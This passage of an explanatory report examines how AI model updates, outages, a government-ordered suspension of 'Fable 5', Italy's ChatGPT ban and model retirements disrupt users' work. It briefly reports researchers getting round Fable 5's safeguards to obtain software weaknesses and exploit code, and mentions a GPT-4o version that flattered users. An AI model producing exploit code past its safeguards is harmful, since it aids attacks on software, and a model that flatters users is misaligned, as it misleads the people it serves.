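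Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would change from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was a good predictor only among questions the old version was known to have answered correctly. On the full set of questions, it did little better than chance. No signal worked best for every task and every update. Checking only the questions on which the old version had low confidence would not solve the problem either, because on programming tasks that confidence had little connection with the new errors.

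The effect of an update can also depend on how the user has set up the task. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how well a passage answers a search query and compared the grades with those of human assessors. With simple instructions, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement from 56% to 36% on one collection of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. With more structured instructions, the same move raised agreement from 39% to 45% and from 50% to 51%. The analyst cannot predict from a provider's average test result whether an update will improve or worsen her own results.

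Yu and colleagues report that the first of these setups lost 28% of the judgements GPT-4o Mini had got right. However, that figure fits their accuracy results only as a share of all judgements, which would mean GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of its predecessor's correct ones. Smaller updates caused much smaller losses. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the loss was 2.3% of all judgements, or about one in twenty of the earlier correct ones.

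Each of these versions had its own name, so none of the changes was silent. The studies show what a user would face if a provider made the same switch without changing the model's name, but not how often providers do this.

### Why update at all

A version that never changes keeps all its faults. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users would have kept flattering them if OpenAI had not changed it. The data a model works on also changes, so a model that read last year's accounts well may make mistakes when companies report in a new format. Researchers call this dataset shift, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) treats it as a main reason for updating. The paper notes that people working with an AI eventually recover from the disruption of an update as they learn how the new version behaves, although in medicine the period before they recover could be dangerous.

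Whether an update helps a particular user depends on how long they have to recover before the next one. Suppose the analyst learns the new version's weak spots as well as she knew the old one's, and again catches four errors in five. She then misses 14 of its 70 errors per 1,000 tasks, compared with the 20 she missed per 1,000 with the old version. If learning the weak spots takes her 300 tasks, she misses 12 errors in that time instead of 6, and needs another 1,000 tasks to make up the difference. At ten briefs a day, the 1,300 tasks take 130 working days, or about six months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If every update changed where the errors occur as much as this one did, she would never catch up.

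Developers can make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors to the usual training objective, and found that they could avoid some of these errors with little loss of accuracy, but that avoiding nearly all of them reduced accuracy more. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old version, but this clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. Going back to the old version altogether can be worse still. In one pair of Llama models, Yu and colleagues found that downgrading lost about three times as many correct judgements as upgrading had.

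### What pinning a version secures

Users can often control when their model changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated copy, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, instead of a general name that the provider can switch to a newer model. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. Pinning is mainly available to people who reach a model through its API, the interface that lets other software call it. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently meant.

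Pinning would have spared the analyst most of the trouble in the uncaught-errors example, because the old version's mistakes would have stayed where she expected them. She could also have run an acceptance test by trying the new version on old files before switching. The three Claude Code changes of 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, so a firm that called the same models through its own software avoided them. But pinning a model does not prevent faults in the service that runs it. The serving faults of 2025 did affect the API, and asking for a particular version of Claude Sonnet 4 would not have kept a request off a faulty server.

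The customer also has to take the provider's word that the name still refers to the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they studied published enough information for an outsider to match the system answering a request to the one in its published safety tests. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competing uses, which might discourage outsiders from testing. Setting a model's temperature to zero removes most of the randomness from its answers, but doesn't guarantee that the provider will keep the same version in place.

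Sometimes there is no dated version to pin. In March 2025, OpenAI made the GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT available through the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest", and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that OpenAI never released a dated copy of that version. OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February 2026. The most recent GPT-4o that developers could still pin was from November 2024, and it too will be available only until OpenAI retires it.

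## When access stops without warning

A user who has pinned a model version can still lose access if the provider's servers fail or a government orders the provider to cut off its customers. The user then has to work alone or with a substitute.

Short interruptions are common. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026, drawn largely from the companies' own status pages. About half, 3,085, happened at 17 companies that train and serve their own models, and the rest at cloud hosts, coding tools and other infrastructure. Most of the 3,085 were short or did not affect the models and tools that developers work with. Wu counts 709 that affected those models and tools and lasted between one hour and one day.

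Anthropic had 303 of these 709 incidents, totaling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totaling 887 hours. The average incident lasted 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 hours at OpenAI, and each company had an incident under way for roughly 5% of the period. These figures don't show which company is more reliable, since one may post minor faults that the other leaves out. They also overstate how often customers lost access, because an incident counts even if it affected only one model or a small share of requests.

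Suppose, pessimistically, that every such incident stopped all work with the model. An analyst who works 240 days a year would be without it for 5% of them, or 12 days. Rao, who writes ten briefs a day with the model and four without, would lose 6 × 12 = 72 briefs out of 2,400, or 3%. Moss, who can manage only two without it, would lose 96, or 4%. Both could probably make up some of the difference later. Ordinary outages therefore reduce a year's output only slightly, and they do the most harm on the afternoon before a deadline.

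Wu found that 95% of providers' status reports named no root cause. Among the developer disruptions that were explained, the most common cause was a fault at a cloud company the provider relied on (27%), followed by changes to software or settings (20%) and too much demand (19%). A fairly typical disruption on 4 March 2026 lasted half an hour. According to OpenAI (2026), an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which temporarily left the company with too little capacity to run its models.

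### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

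The order did not cover American citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. The company announced the shutdown the same evening, while already removing access, so customers had almost no time to prepare.

The government had acted after hearing that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic replied that older and less capable models could do the same, and that the order fell short of the transparent legal process it thought such decisions needed. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove (2026),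 in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the Amazon technique. The filter blocked it in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. For a programmer whose work often triggered the filter, A was lower after the outage than before it. Anthropic announced the change, but a customer who had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would still have had to test it again in July.

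I think this episode is better evidence that the supply of AI is fragile than that people had become dependent on it. Fable 5 was three days old, so few people could have forgotten how to work without it. Other Claude models kept running, and somebody who had used Opus 4.8 the week before could go back to it, so S was close to their old level of output. The model and the servers worked, and the company was solvent and willing to sell, but one letter ended access almost immediately and nobody could say when it would return.

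The same order would have done more damage a year later, once firms had built their work around Fable 5 and Anthropic had perhaps retired Opus 4.8. Figures for ordinary outages don't capture this risk, because Wu's 709 incidents exclude any outage longer than a day. The suspension lasted about 18 days, or 430 hours, roughly half the combined length of the 303 incidents counted at Anthropic in nearly two years.

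Governments can also step in before a model is released, when customers don't yet have access to lose. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. If earlier testing leads the government to raise objections before launch, customers should face fewer sudden withdrawals, though a weakness found after launch could still prompt one.

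### Three services down on one morning

Anyone who lost Fable 5 in June could switch to another Claude model or to a competitor. For part of the morning on 3 September 2026, both fallbacks failed because Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok had outages at the same time.

| | Problems began (Eastern time) | Problems ended | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | Infrastructure issues |
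| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | A routing error |

The times for Claude come from a copy of Anthropic's status log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and the end time of ChatGPT's incident comes from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That is probably an upper limit, because a company usually keeps an incident open while it checks that a repair has worked. OpenAI had applied a fix and was already monitoring the recovery at 11:50, so all three services may have been failing together for closer to an hour.

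Users couldn't fall back on Claude's older models as they could in June. Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026) reproduces the log of Cursor, a programming tool that passes users' requests to models from Anthropic and other companies. Cursor reported errors from five Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and the still older Opus 4.6, and blamed a fault at Anthropic. Parts of Cursor were down for over two hours. Staff and students at Duke University who opened the IT department's notice, *AI* (2026), learned that OpenAI's services were down, that Claude was also having problems, and that there was no estimate of when OpenAI would recover.

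During the outage, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku (Anthropic's cheapest model) and Google's Gemini models still seemed to be working. Ticong notes that some Gemini users complained of failed or slow answers, but Google had not confirmed any widespread fault.

Of the three outages, those of Grok and Claude probably had the same cause. They began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised publicly to its "impacted compute partners". ITPro had reported in May that Anthropic was renting all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. But the evidence is circumstantial. SpaceXAI did not name the partners and, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), did not disclose what had gone wrong in Memphis. Anthropic mentioned only infrastructure.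 It also runs Claude on computers from several other companies, which may be why Haiku kept working.

ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later, and OpenAI attributed it to a routing error, which sounds like a separate fault. Some users thought people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. This is possible in principle, since a sudden surge in traffic can expose a hidden routing fault. But OpenAI did not mention excess demand in that explanation, and none of the companies had linked the incidents when Ticong wrote the next day.

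Coincidence is also more plausible than it seems. Suppose that the 303 incidents at Anthropic and the 175 at OpenAI had fallen at random over the 16,000 hours that the registry covers. Two incidents overlap if one begins while the other is still running, so the expected number of overlapping pairs is:

303 × 175 × (2.8 + 5.1) / 16,000 ≈ 26

Chance alone would therefore produce an overlap slightly more than once a month. Most overlaps would involve partial faults that few people noticed, and two major outages on the same morning would be much rarer. Still, a firm that keeps ChatGPT as its fallback for Claude should expect both to be impaired at once occasionally, even if the two companies shared no equipment.

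### Italy's month without ChatGPT

News of an outage shows that a service stopped, but not what its users then failed to do. Economists got their first good chance to measure this in 2023. On 1 April, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train its models. The ban lasted until late April. Because people elsewhere in Europe kept their access, researchers could treat the ban as a natural experiment and estimate its effect as:

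Effect = (change in Italy) − (change in comparison countries)

Two research teams did this with records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from Monday 3 April with the same days the week before. The output of experienced Italian developers did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as resolving reported problems. Less experienced Italian developers were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days, but the difference then shrank.

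In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT until four weeks after it. During the ban, Italians' code output fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries, and their use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. When access returned, their knowledge sharing, such as reviewing one another's code and discussing problems, rose by 9.6%.

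The different lengths of the two studies probably explain much of the disagreement. A programmer who loses ChatGPT on Saturday still has last week's half-finished work on Monday, and may need help only when starting something unfamiliar. Bonabi and colleagues themselves argue that software development moves through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback that a few days can't capture. Four days also provide too little data to distinguish a 6% fall from the normal variation in programming.

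The teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether a person did any work of a given kind on a given day. Their measure would detect a developer who stopped working during the ban, but not one who slowed from saving ten pieces of code a day to five.

An earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its headline result was that Italian developers' output had fallen by half, as measured by software releases, meaning finished versions that other people can download. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of making a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Other measures of output showed no significant change,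 and developers without an affiliation were unaffected. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that people had spent those two days finding ways round the ban. The 2024 paper replaced this version and no longer claims that output halved.

The two studies' results for beginners conflict, and differences in timing and measurement do not fully explain why. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did more without ChatGPT, and suggest that faulty answers had been slowing them down. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the mistakes 39% of the time. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners lost the most output. Both findings could be right if beginners first turned to simple work they could do alone and later ran out of it, but neither study shows this happening.

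The 6.4% figure is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If one in four had been using it regularly and the ban affected no one else, these users' output fell by about a quarter. During the ban, developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, and could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this kind of evasion and concluded that it had not much affected their estimates. Investors seem to have noticed the loss as well. Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did worse during the ban than shares in firms with less.

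All of this happened in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and programmers typically copied code between it and their own files. Few had used it long enough to lose a skill, and none had handed it a whole day's work, as they now can with AI agents. The studies show that removing even a weak, new tool reduced output within a month. I expect the loss would be larger today, but the Italian data can't show by how much.

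### New software waits while old software runs

Wu's registry supplies more recent evidence, from traders who write programs on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger on which people trade digital currencies and run small programs called contracts. Some traders write contracts that buy a currency on one exchange and sell it at a higher price on another in a single transaction. The ledger records every new contract and every trade, so Wu could see whether the same traders kept writing contracts and trading when an AI provider went down.

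The main analysis covers 8,997 operators and compares days with an outage at Anthropic or OpenAI with other days, allowing for the month and the day of the week. These are the estimates for an outage of eight hours:

| | Operators releasing a new trading program, relative to normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
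| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

A third fewer operators than normal released a new program on the day of the outage, and the same was true two days later. Wu's explanation is that programs are at different stages when an outage begins. Those in final testing miss their release that day, and those at an earlier stage miss a release planned for later in the week. The increase on the third day would then be the delayed programs coming out, although it could be chance. Over the four days, operators made about 15% fewer releases than normal. Some of the missing programs may have appeared on the fifth or sixth day, which this analysis does not cover.

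Meanwhile, the existing programs kept trading. During outages at any of the 17 model companies, the number of these price-difference trades on Ethereum was 0.99 times its normal level, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.02. On Base, a faster and cheaper network connected to Ethereum, it was 1.00. Wu points out that the bots could hardly consult a language model before each trade. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions every 12 seconds and a winning bot decides within milliseconds, whereas a language model takes several seconds to answer.

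The evidence for the delay is weaker than the evidence that trading continued. The ledger doesn't record who uses AI, and one person may operate several addresses. Operators also write many contracts unrelated to trading, and releases of these barely changed during outages (0.94 of normal, and possibly no change). Wu takes this as a sign that the outages, rather than some general disturbance, delayed the trading programs. But people presumably use AI to write other contracts too, so it is a little odd that those weren't also delayed. Perhaps many of them are routine copies. The difference between the two kinds of contract is barely statistically significant. On Base, releases of new trading programs fell on some measures and stayed level on others.

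Trading by liquidators did decline. Liquidators repay part of a loan when the borrower's collateral has lost too much value, and take the collateral at a discount. During outages they made between a quarter and a half of their usual number of trades, depending on which outages and comparison days Wu used. If the bots had needed a model to run, liquidations should have dropped when the outage began and recovered when it ended, but they did not consistently do so. Liquidations also come in bursts when prices fall, so the outages may have coincided with quiet periods, but Wu leaves the decline unexplained.

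Outages pose different risks to owners who used a model to build a product and owners whose product needs a model to run. Cursor calls a model every time a user asks for help, so when the Claude models failed on 3 September, requests that relied on them failed too. A trading bot built with a model's help can keep running without it. But if market conditions change during an outage and the bot begins to lose money, its operator has to repair it without the model or switch it off.

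### Support agents who stayed faster

The best evidence that people keep some of their gains when an AI tool fails comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied support agents whose software suggested replies in customer chats. When the software broke down, agents who had used it for several months still worked faster than they had before they got it. As Wu puts it, part of the gain had become embedded in their learned routines.

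The tool had left its users better at working alone, so U had risen above U0. This field result, from people doing their ordinary jobs, counts against the claim that regular use of AI always weakens unaided performance.

I don't think it carries over to every kind of work. Support agents meet the same problems again and again, so a suggestion that worked once is worth remembering. They read each suggestion, decide whether to send it, and find out within minutes whether it solved the customer's problem, which is close to ideal practice. A programmer writing a new trading contract needs code that does not exist yet, so remembering last month's answers helps less. The purchasing analyst is somewhere in between. After a few hundred drafts she may well have picked up a better way to lay out a brief, but she rarely learns whether a recommendation was right, so her judgement of suppliers doesn't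 improve in the same way.

The agents' speed during short outages is strong evidence that such workers can get through an outage, but weaker evidence about how they would do after months without the software. An agent may keep up the pace for an afternoon by reusing familiar replies and putting off the hardest cases until the software returns.

### What people do instead

The four-day diary study by Oh and colleagues shows how people cope without access, which statistics on output don't, though it was gentler than a real outage. The ten participants, six of them students, had volunteered, knew the start date and length beforehand, and could quit at any time. One undergraduate said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. People with urgent work they couldn't do alone would have been less likely to take part, so the study probably understates the harm.

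Their most common response was to lower the stakes. A graduate student who always had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided they did not have to be perfect. The undergraduate gave up organising information, which she would normally have left to the model. A DJ looking up equipment found the search took too long to be worth it. Others maintained the quality of their work but spent more time on it. A private English tutor was nervous about how long it took to find teaching materials, and had to rearrange her schedule or work late.

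Several people went back to ordinary search engines and found them surprisingly tiring. They had to choose keywords, try again with different ones and piece the results together, which they had done without complaint a few years earlier. Searching may have felt harder because they now had a faster method to compare it with, rather than because they had become worse at it.

The four days also had benefits. Participants understood their work better when they had to follow every step of the reasoning, and they felt the results were more their own. With less time, they had to choose what mattered, and some realised that they had been handing over the central tasks of their profession along with the chores. One graduate student, however, said she was a researcher, not a developer, and did not think she needed to invest in learning to code. If she is right about her career, her low U in coding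 is a sensible choice, but she will need a substitute whenever the model is unavailable.

Postponing work was reasonable for people who knew which day the model would return. In a real outage, nobody knows this. Most incidents end within hours, so waiting is usually reasonable, but Fable 5's users had no return date and would have waited more than two weeks. The longer people wait, the more work they have to catch up on afterward.

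### What stops, what slows and what carries on

When access ends, work stops if every step calls the model or if the person has never been able to do it alone. In the purchasing department, a web page that uses the model to answer suppliers' questions would stop working immediately, and a recruit couldn't complete any analysis they know how to request but not how to perform. The evidence for a complete stop is thin, however, consisting of products like Cursor and the undergraduate's remark about coding. Nobody has measured how much of a typical firm's work would stop in this way.

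Most other work slows down. Analysts can still write briefs by hand, as the Italian developers could still write code, but they write fewer. New projects are delayed more than those nearing completion, so a short outage can look harmless to a manager who counts only finished work. A day's count of briefs may also understate the slowdown, since an analyst under pressure may skip checking the footnotes.

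Work continues during an outage if the model has already done its part. A spreadsheet that the model helped build last year will still add up this morning's invoices, and an analyst who has learned a good routine can still follow it. But the spreadsheet will fail when a supplier changes its invoice format, and the routine will stop fitting when the firm begins buying something unfamiliar. Either problem is unlikely to arise during a three-hour outage but possible during one of eighteen days.

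## When a model is retired for good

Most people can get through an outage by waiting, but a retired model doesn't come back, so its users have to replace it. The time they have to prepare depends on how much notice the provider gives.

### Announcement, notice and shutdown

OpenAI classifies each model in its API as active, deprecated or shut down. Customers can use a deprecated model until the shutdown date OpenAI has set, after which all requests for it through the standard API fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes similar steps, with an extra "legacy" stage for models that no longer receive updates. Both companies recommend a replacement and email API customers who are using the model.

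The amount of notice varies considerably. Kim (2026) describes the terms set by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *When the Model Retires*, a study of how software developers respond to retirements. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its cloud service, sets its own retirement dates.

| Provider | Notice for ordinary models | Shorter notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months | Three months for specialised variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews, less if safety or compliance requires it |
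| Anthropic | At least 60 days | None listed |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date, published at release | At least two weeks for previews |
| Microsoft | A retirement date 18 months after launch | Emergency retirement for security or compliance problems |

Providers can change these terms. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* still promised at least six months' notice, and Anthropic had given about that much for the retirements it announced in January and June of that year. It has given between 60 and 114 days for every retirement announced since then. Anthropic does publish a date before which it won't retire each active model, and for Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027.

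OpenAI has also given less notice than it promises in its policy. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API three months later, on 14 January 2027, citing no safety or compliance reason. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Customers who reach a model through another company's product may lose it sooner. GitHub (2026), in *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1*, gave users of its Copilot coding assistant 25 days' notice that it would drop the model on 1 June 2026. OpenAI's own API will keep serving GPT-4.1 for seven months after that.

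### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI's notice periods cover its API, and the company has given ordinary ChatGPT users much less time. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the older models, and old conversations opened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

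Many users protested, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user could select it again. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever deprecated it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, and because they preferred its warmth. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since improved in these respects, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

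That 0.1% share makes the demand look smaller than it was. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, the total includes the many who didn't pay and so could not have chosen GPT-4o. ChatGPT also had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them is about 700,000 people.

Organisations had longer to adjust. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular job. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that also lets these customers keep some older models for a limited transition period.

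Later retirements have drawn complaints too. When OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

### What people wrote under #keep4o

The protesters gathered on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, the days around the first removal. Two people read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained.

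About 13% of the posts described practical dependence. One person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow. About 27% described attachment to the model as a companion, including 6% that described both. Among the 501 posts that expressed either kind of dependence, 80% mentioned attachment and 38% mentioned practical use. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the ten themes.

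Lai also asked why private disappointment became a campaign. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to make claims about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Lai suggests that people resist more when they feel a change has been forced on them. However, Lai counted talk of choice and consent as rights claims, so part of the link may come from overlap between the categories.

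In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu examined a much larger set of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu wrote the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to sort the posts into them. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two reasons.

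| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

These categories do not show how many complaints were purely practical. Personal support comes closest, since it includes help with work and study, but 63% of posts in that category also cited the relationship as a reason. People who said nothing could replace GPT-4o might have missed one of its functions or its warmth.

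Wu's checks on the sorting are also incomplete, and so far cover only the reasons in a sample of 200 posts. For the six categories in the table, agreement between one human reader and the majority classification from five models ranged from 0.52 for personal support to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both studies found more talk of relationships than of practical use, but neither shows how GPT-4o users as a whole felt. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Even the larger sample is fewer than one account for every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users. The accounts in Wu's study averaged about ten posts each, so a few thousand committed people produced most of the material.

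Someone who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the protest hashtag "keep4o", and a programmer who lost a morning to rewriting instructions may not have posted about it. We can learn from the studies what the protesters cared about, but not how common attachment was, or whether it was more common than disrupted work.

### Soulmate and Replika

Users of Soulmate, an AI companion app, had described similar losses when it shut down completely. Lai summarises a 2024 study by Jaime Banks, who found that users described the end as deletion, departure or death. Their responses depended on what they thought the companion was. Some thought it could be moved and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while others believed it was bound to the app and mourned its death as permanent.

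Replika, another companion app, lost its erotic roleplay features in 2023 but kept running. Lai also cites a study by Ciriello and colleagues, which found that users felt betrayed and experienced the change as the death of their companion. The companion still had its name, so they were mourning the way it used to behave.

GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 resembled the Replika case more than the Soulmate one. Users could continue their old conversations, but GPT-5 wrote the replies. One person in Lai's sample, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For someone who believes this, copying Rui's description into a rival chatbot would not bring him back.

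Lai found few posts about moving to another service, and Wu classed only 2.3% of posts as mainly about alternatives. This fits the idea that protesters saw no substitute. But anyone who had moved happily to a rival had less reason to keep posting, so successful moves would tend to be underrepresented under the hashtag.

These accounts add something the earlier formula leaves out. A firm can measure the best substitute, S, by counting acceptable briefs, but a person attached to GPT-4o may get equally good answers from its successor and still feel they have lost what they valued. Higher benchmark scores won't repair this, whether or not it is an injury to the person.

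### Programs that called a retired model

Software that calls a model automatically provides better evidence of practical losses. Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project's code) from 2024 to September 2026 in which developers moved a program off a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of the 3,933 matching commits about models that had shut down by the time of the search, 72% came after the shutdown date.

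Kim then corrected that figure, because searching for a model's name also finds commits that only update a list of models or mention the name in passing. Two people read a sample of 300 commits and judged just 62% of them to be genuine migrations. False matches were more common among the commits made before a shutdown, so removing them shrinks the early group more than the late one. Suppose that 12 of every 28 early commits and 54 of every 72 late ones were genuine. The late share would then be:

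54 / (12 + 54) = 82%

Kim's estimate, which weights each provider's early and late commits separately, is also 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 84%.

Not all of these late migrations clearly came after the application had started failing, although Kim describes them that way in the abstract. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Some developers may have stopped using the model in time and cleaned up the code later, and others may have had programs nobody was running. Some probably fixed a fault without mentioning it. If the 40% holds generally, about a third of all migrations (0.4 × 82%) were clear repairs after a shutdown.

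The study also does not count projects whose owners never fixed them, and counting them would make the results worse. Of the late commits, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months. Some faults were hard to see because the program hid the error. In one project, a feature for identifying breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

### Whether longer notice helps

Developers migrated earlier when they had more notice. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed its Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots, and 13% of migrations from it were late. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of migrations from them were late. Kim's statistical model implies that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60%.

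That estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API. Kim lists notice periods of 60 to 234 days for other retirements, in which between 59% and 98% of migrations were late, and longer notice did not consistently reduce that share. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for one preview model, and 97% of developers' migrations were still late. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, which may have prompted developers to plan. A year's notice seems to help, but the study provides little evidence on whether four months is better than two.

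Developers may respond less to a retirement date that has been delayed. Google postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and from February to July developers made a steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move off it, with no rush around either date. But in the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, developers made fixes at 25 times the earlier rate.

Retirement rarely drove customers away. Among migrations with a stated destination, only 8% were to another provider, while in a further 16% the customer added a second provider. Developers who reported a fault were no more likely to leave. Kim argues that providers would therefore lose few customers by giving longer notice. But the same finding suggests that they also lose few by giving short notice, so they have little commercial reason to lengthen it.

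Developers who had already been through one retirement were no more likely to migrate on time for the next. Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two, and the share of late migrations was 73% for both the first retirement and later ones. The typical late fix came sooner, after 22 days instead of 45. With so few projects, the true late share could have risen or fallen by as much as 13 percentage points.

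All of this concerns public code on GitHub, much of which belongs to hobbyists. A bank with a support contract may do better, although popular projects in the study were as late as obscure ones.

### What a successor does not inherit

In 93% of the migrations Kim studied, developers simply replaced the old model's name with a new one. That gets a program running again, but only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned tests that could show whether the new model worked as well as the old one. Several things people build around a model may not work with its replacement.

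Prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do, are the most obvious thing that can fail when a model is retired. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), said that every new model will do worse on some prompts, especially those that developers had tuned to the old model's quirks. Kim cites research in which prompts became substantially less accurate when moved to another model, until someone re-optimised them. Settings can fail too. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, and requests that include it now return an error.

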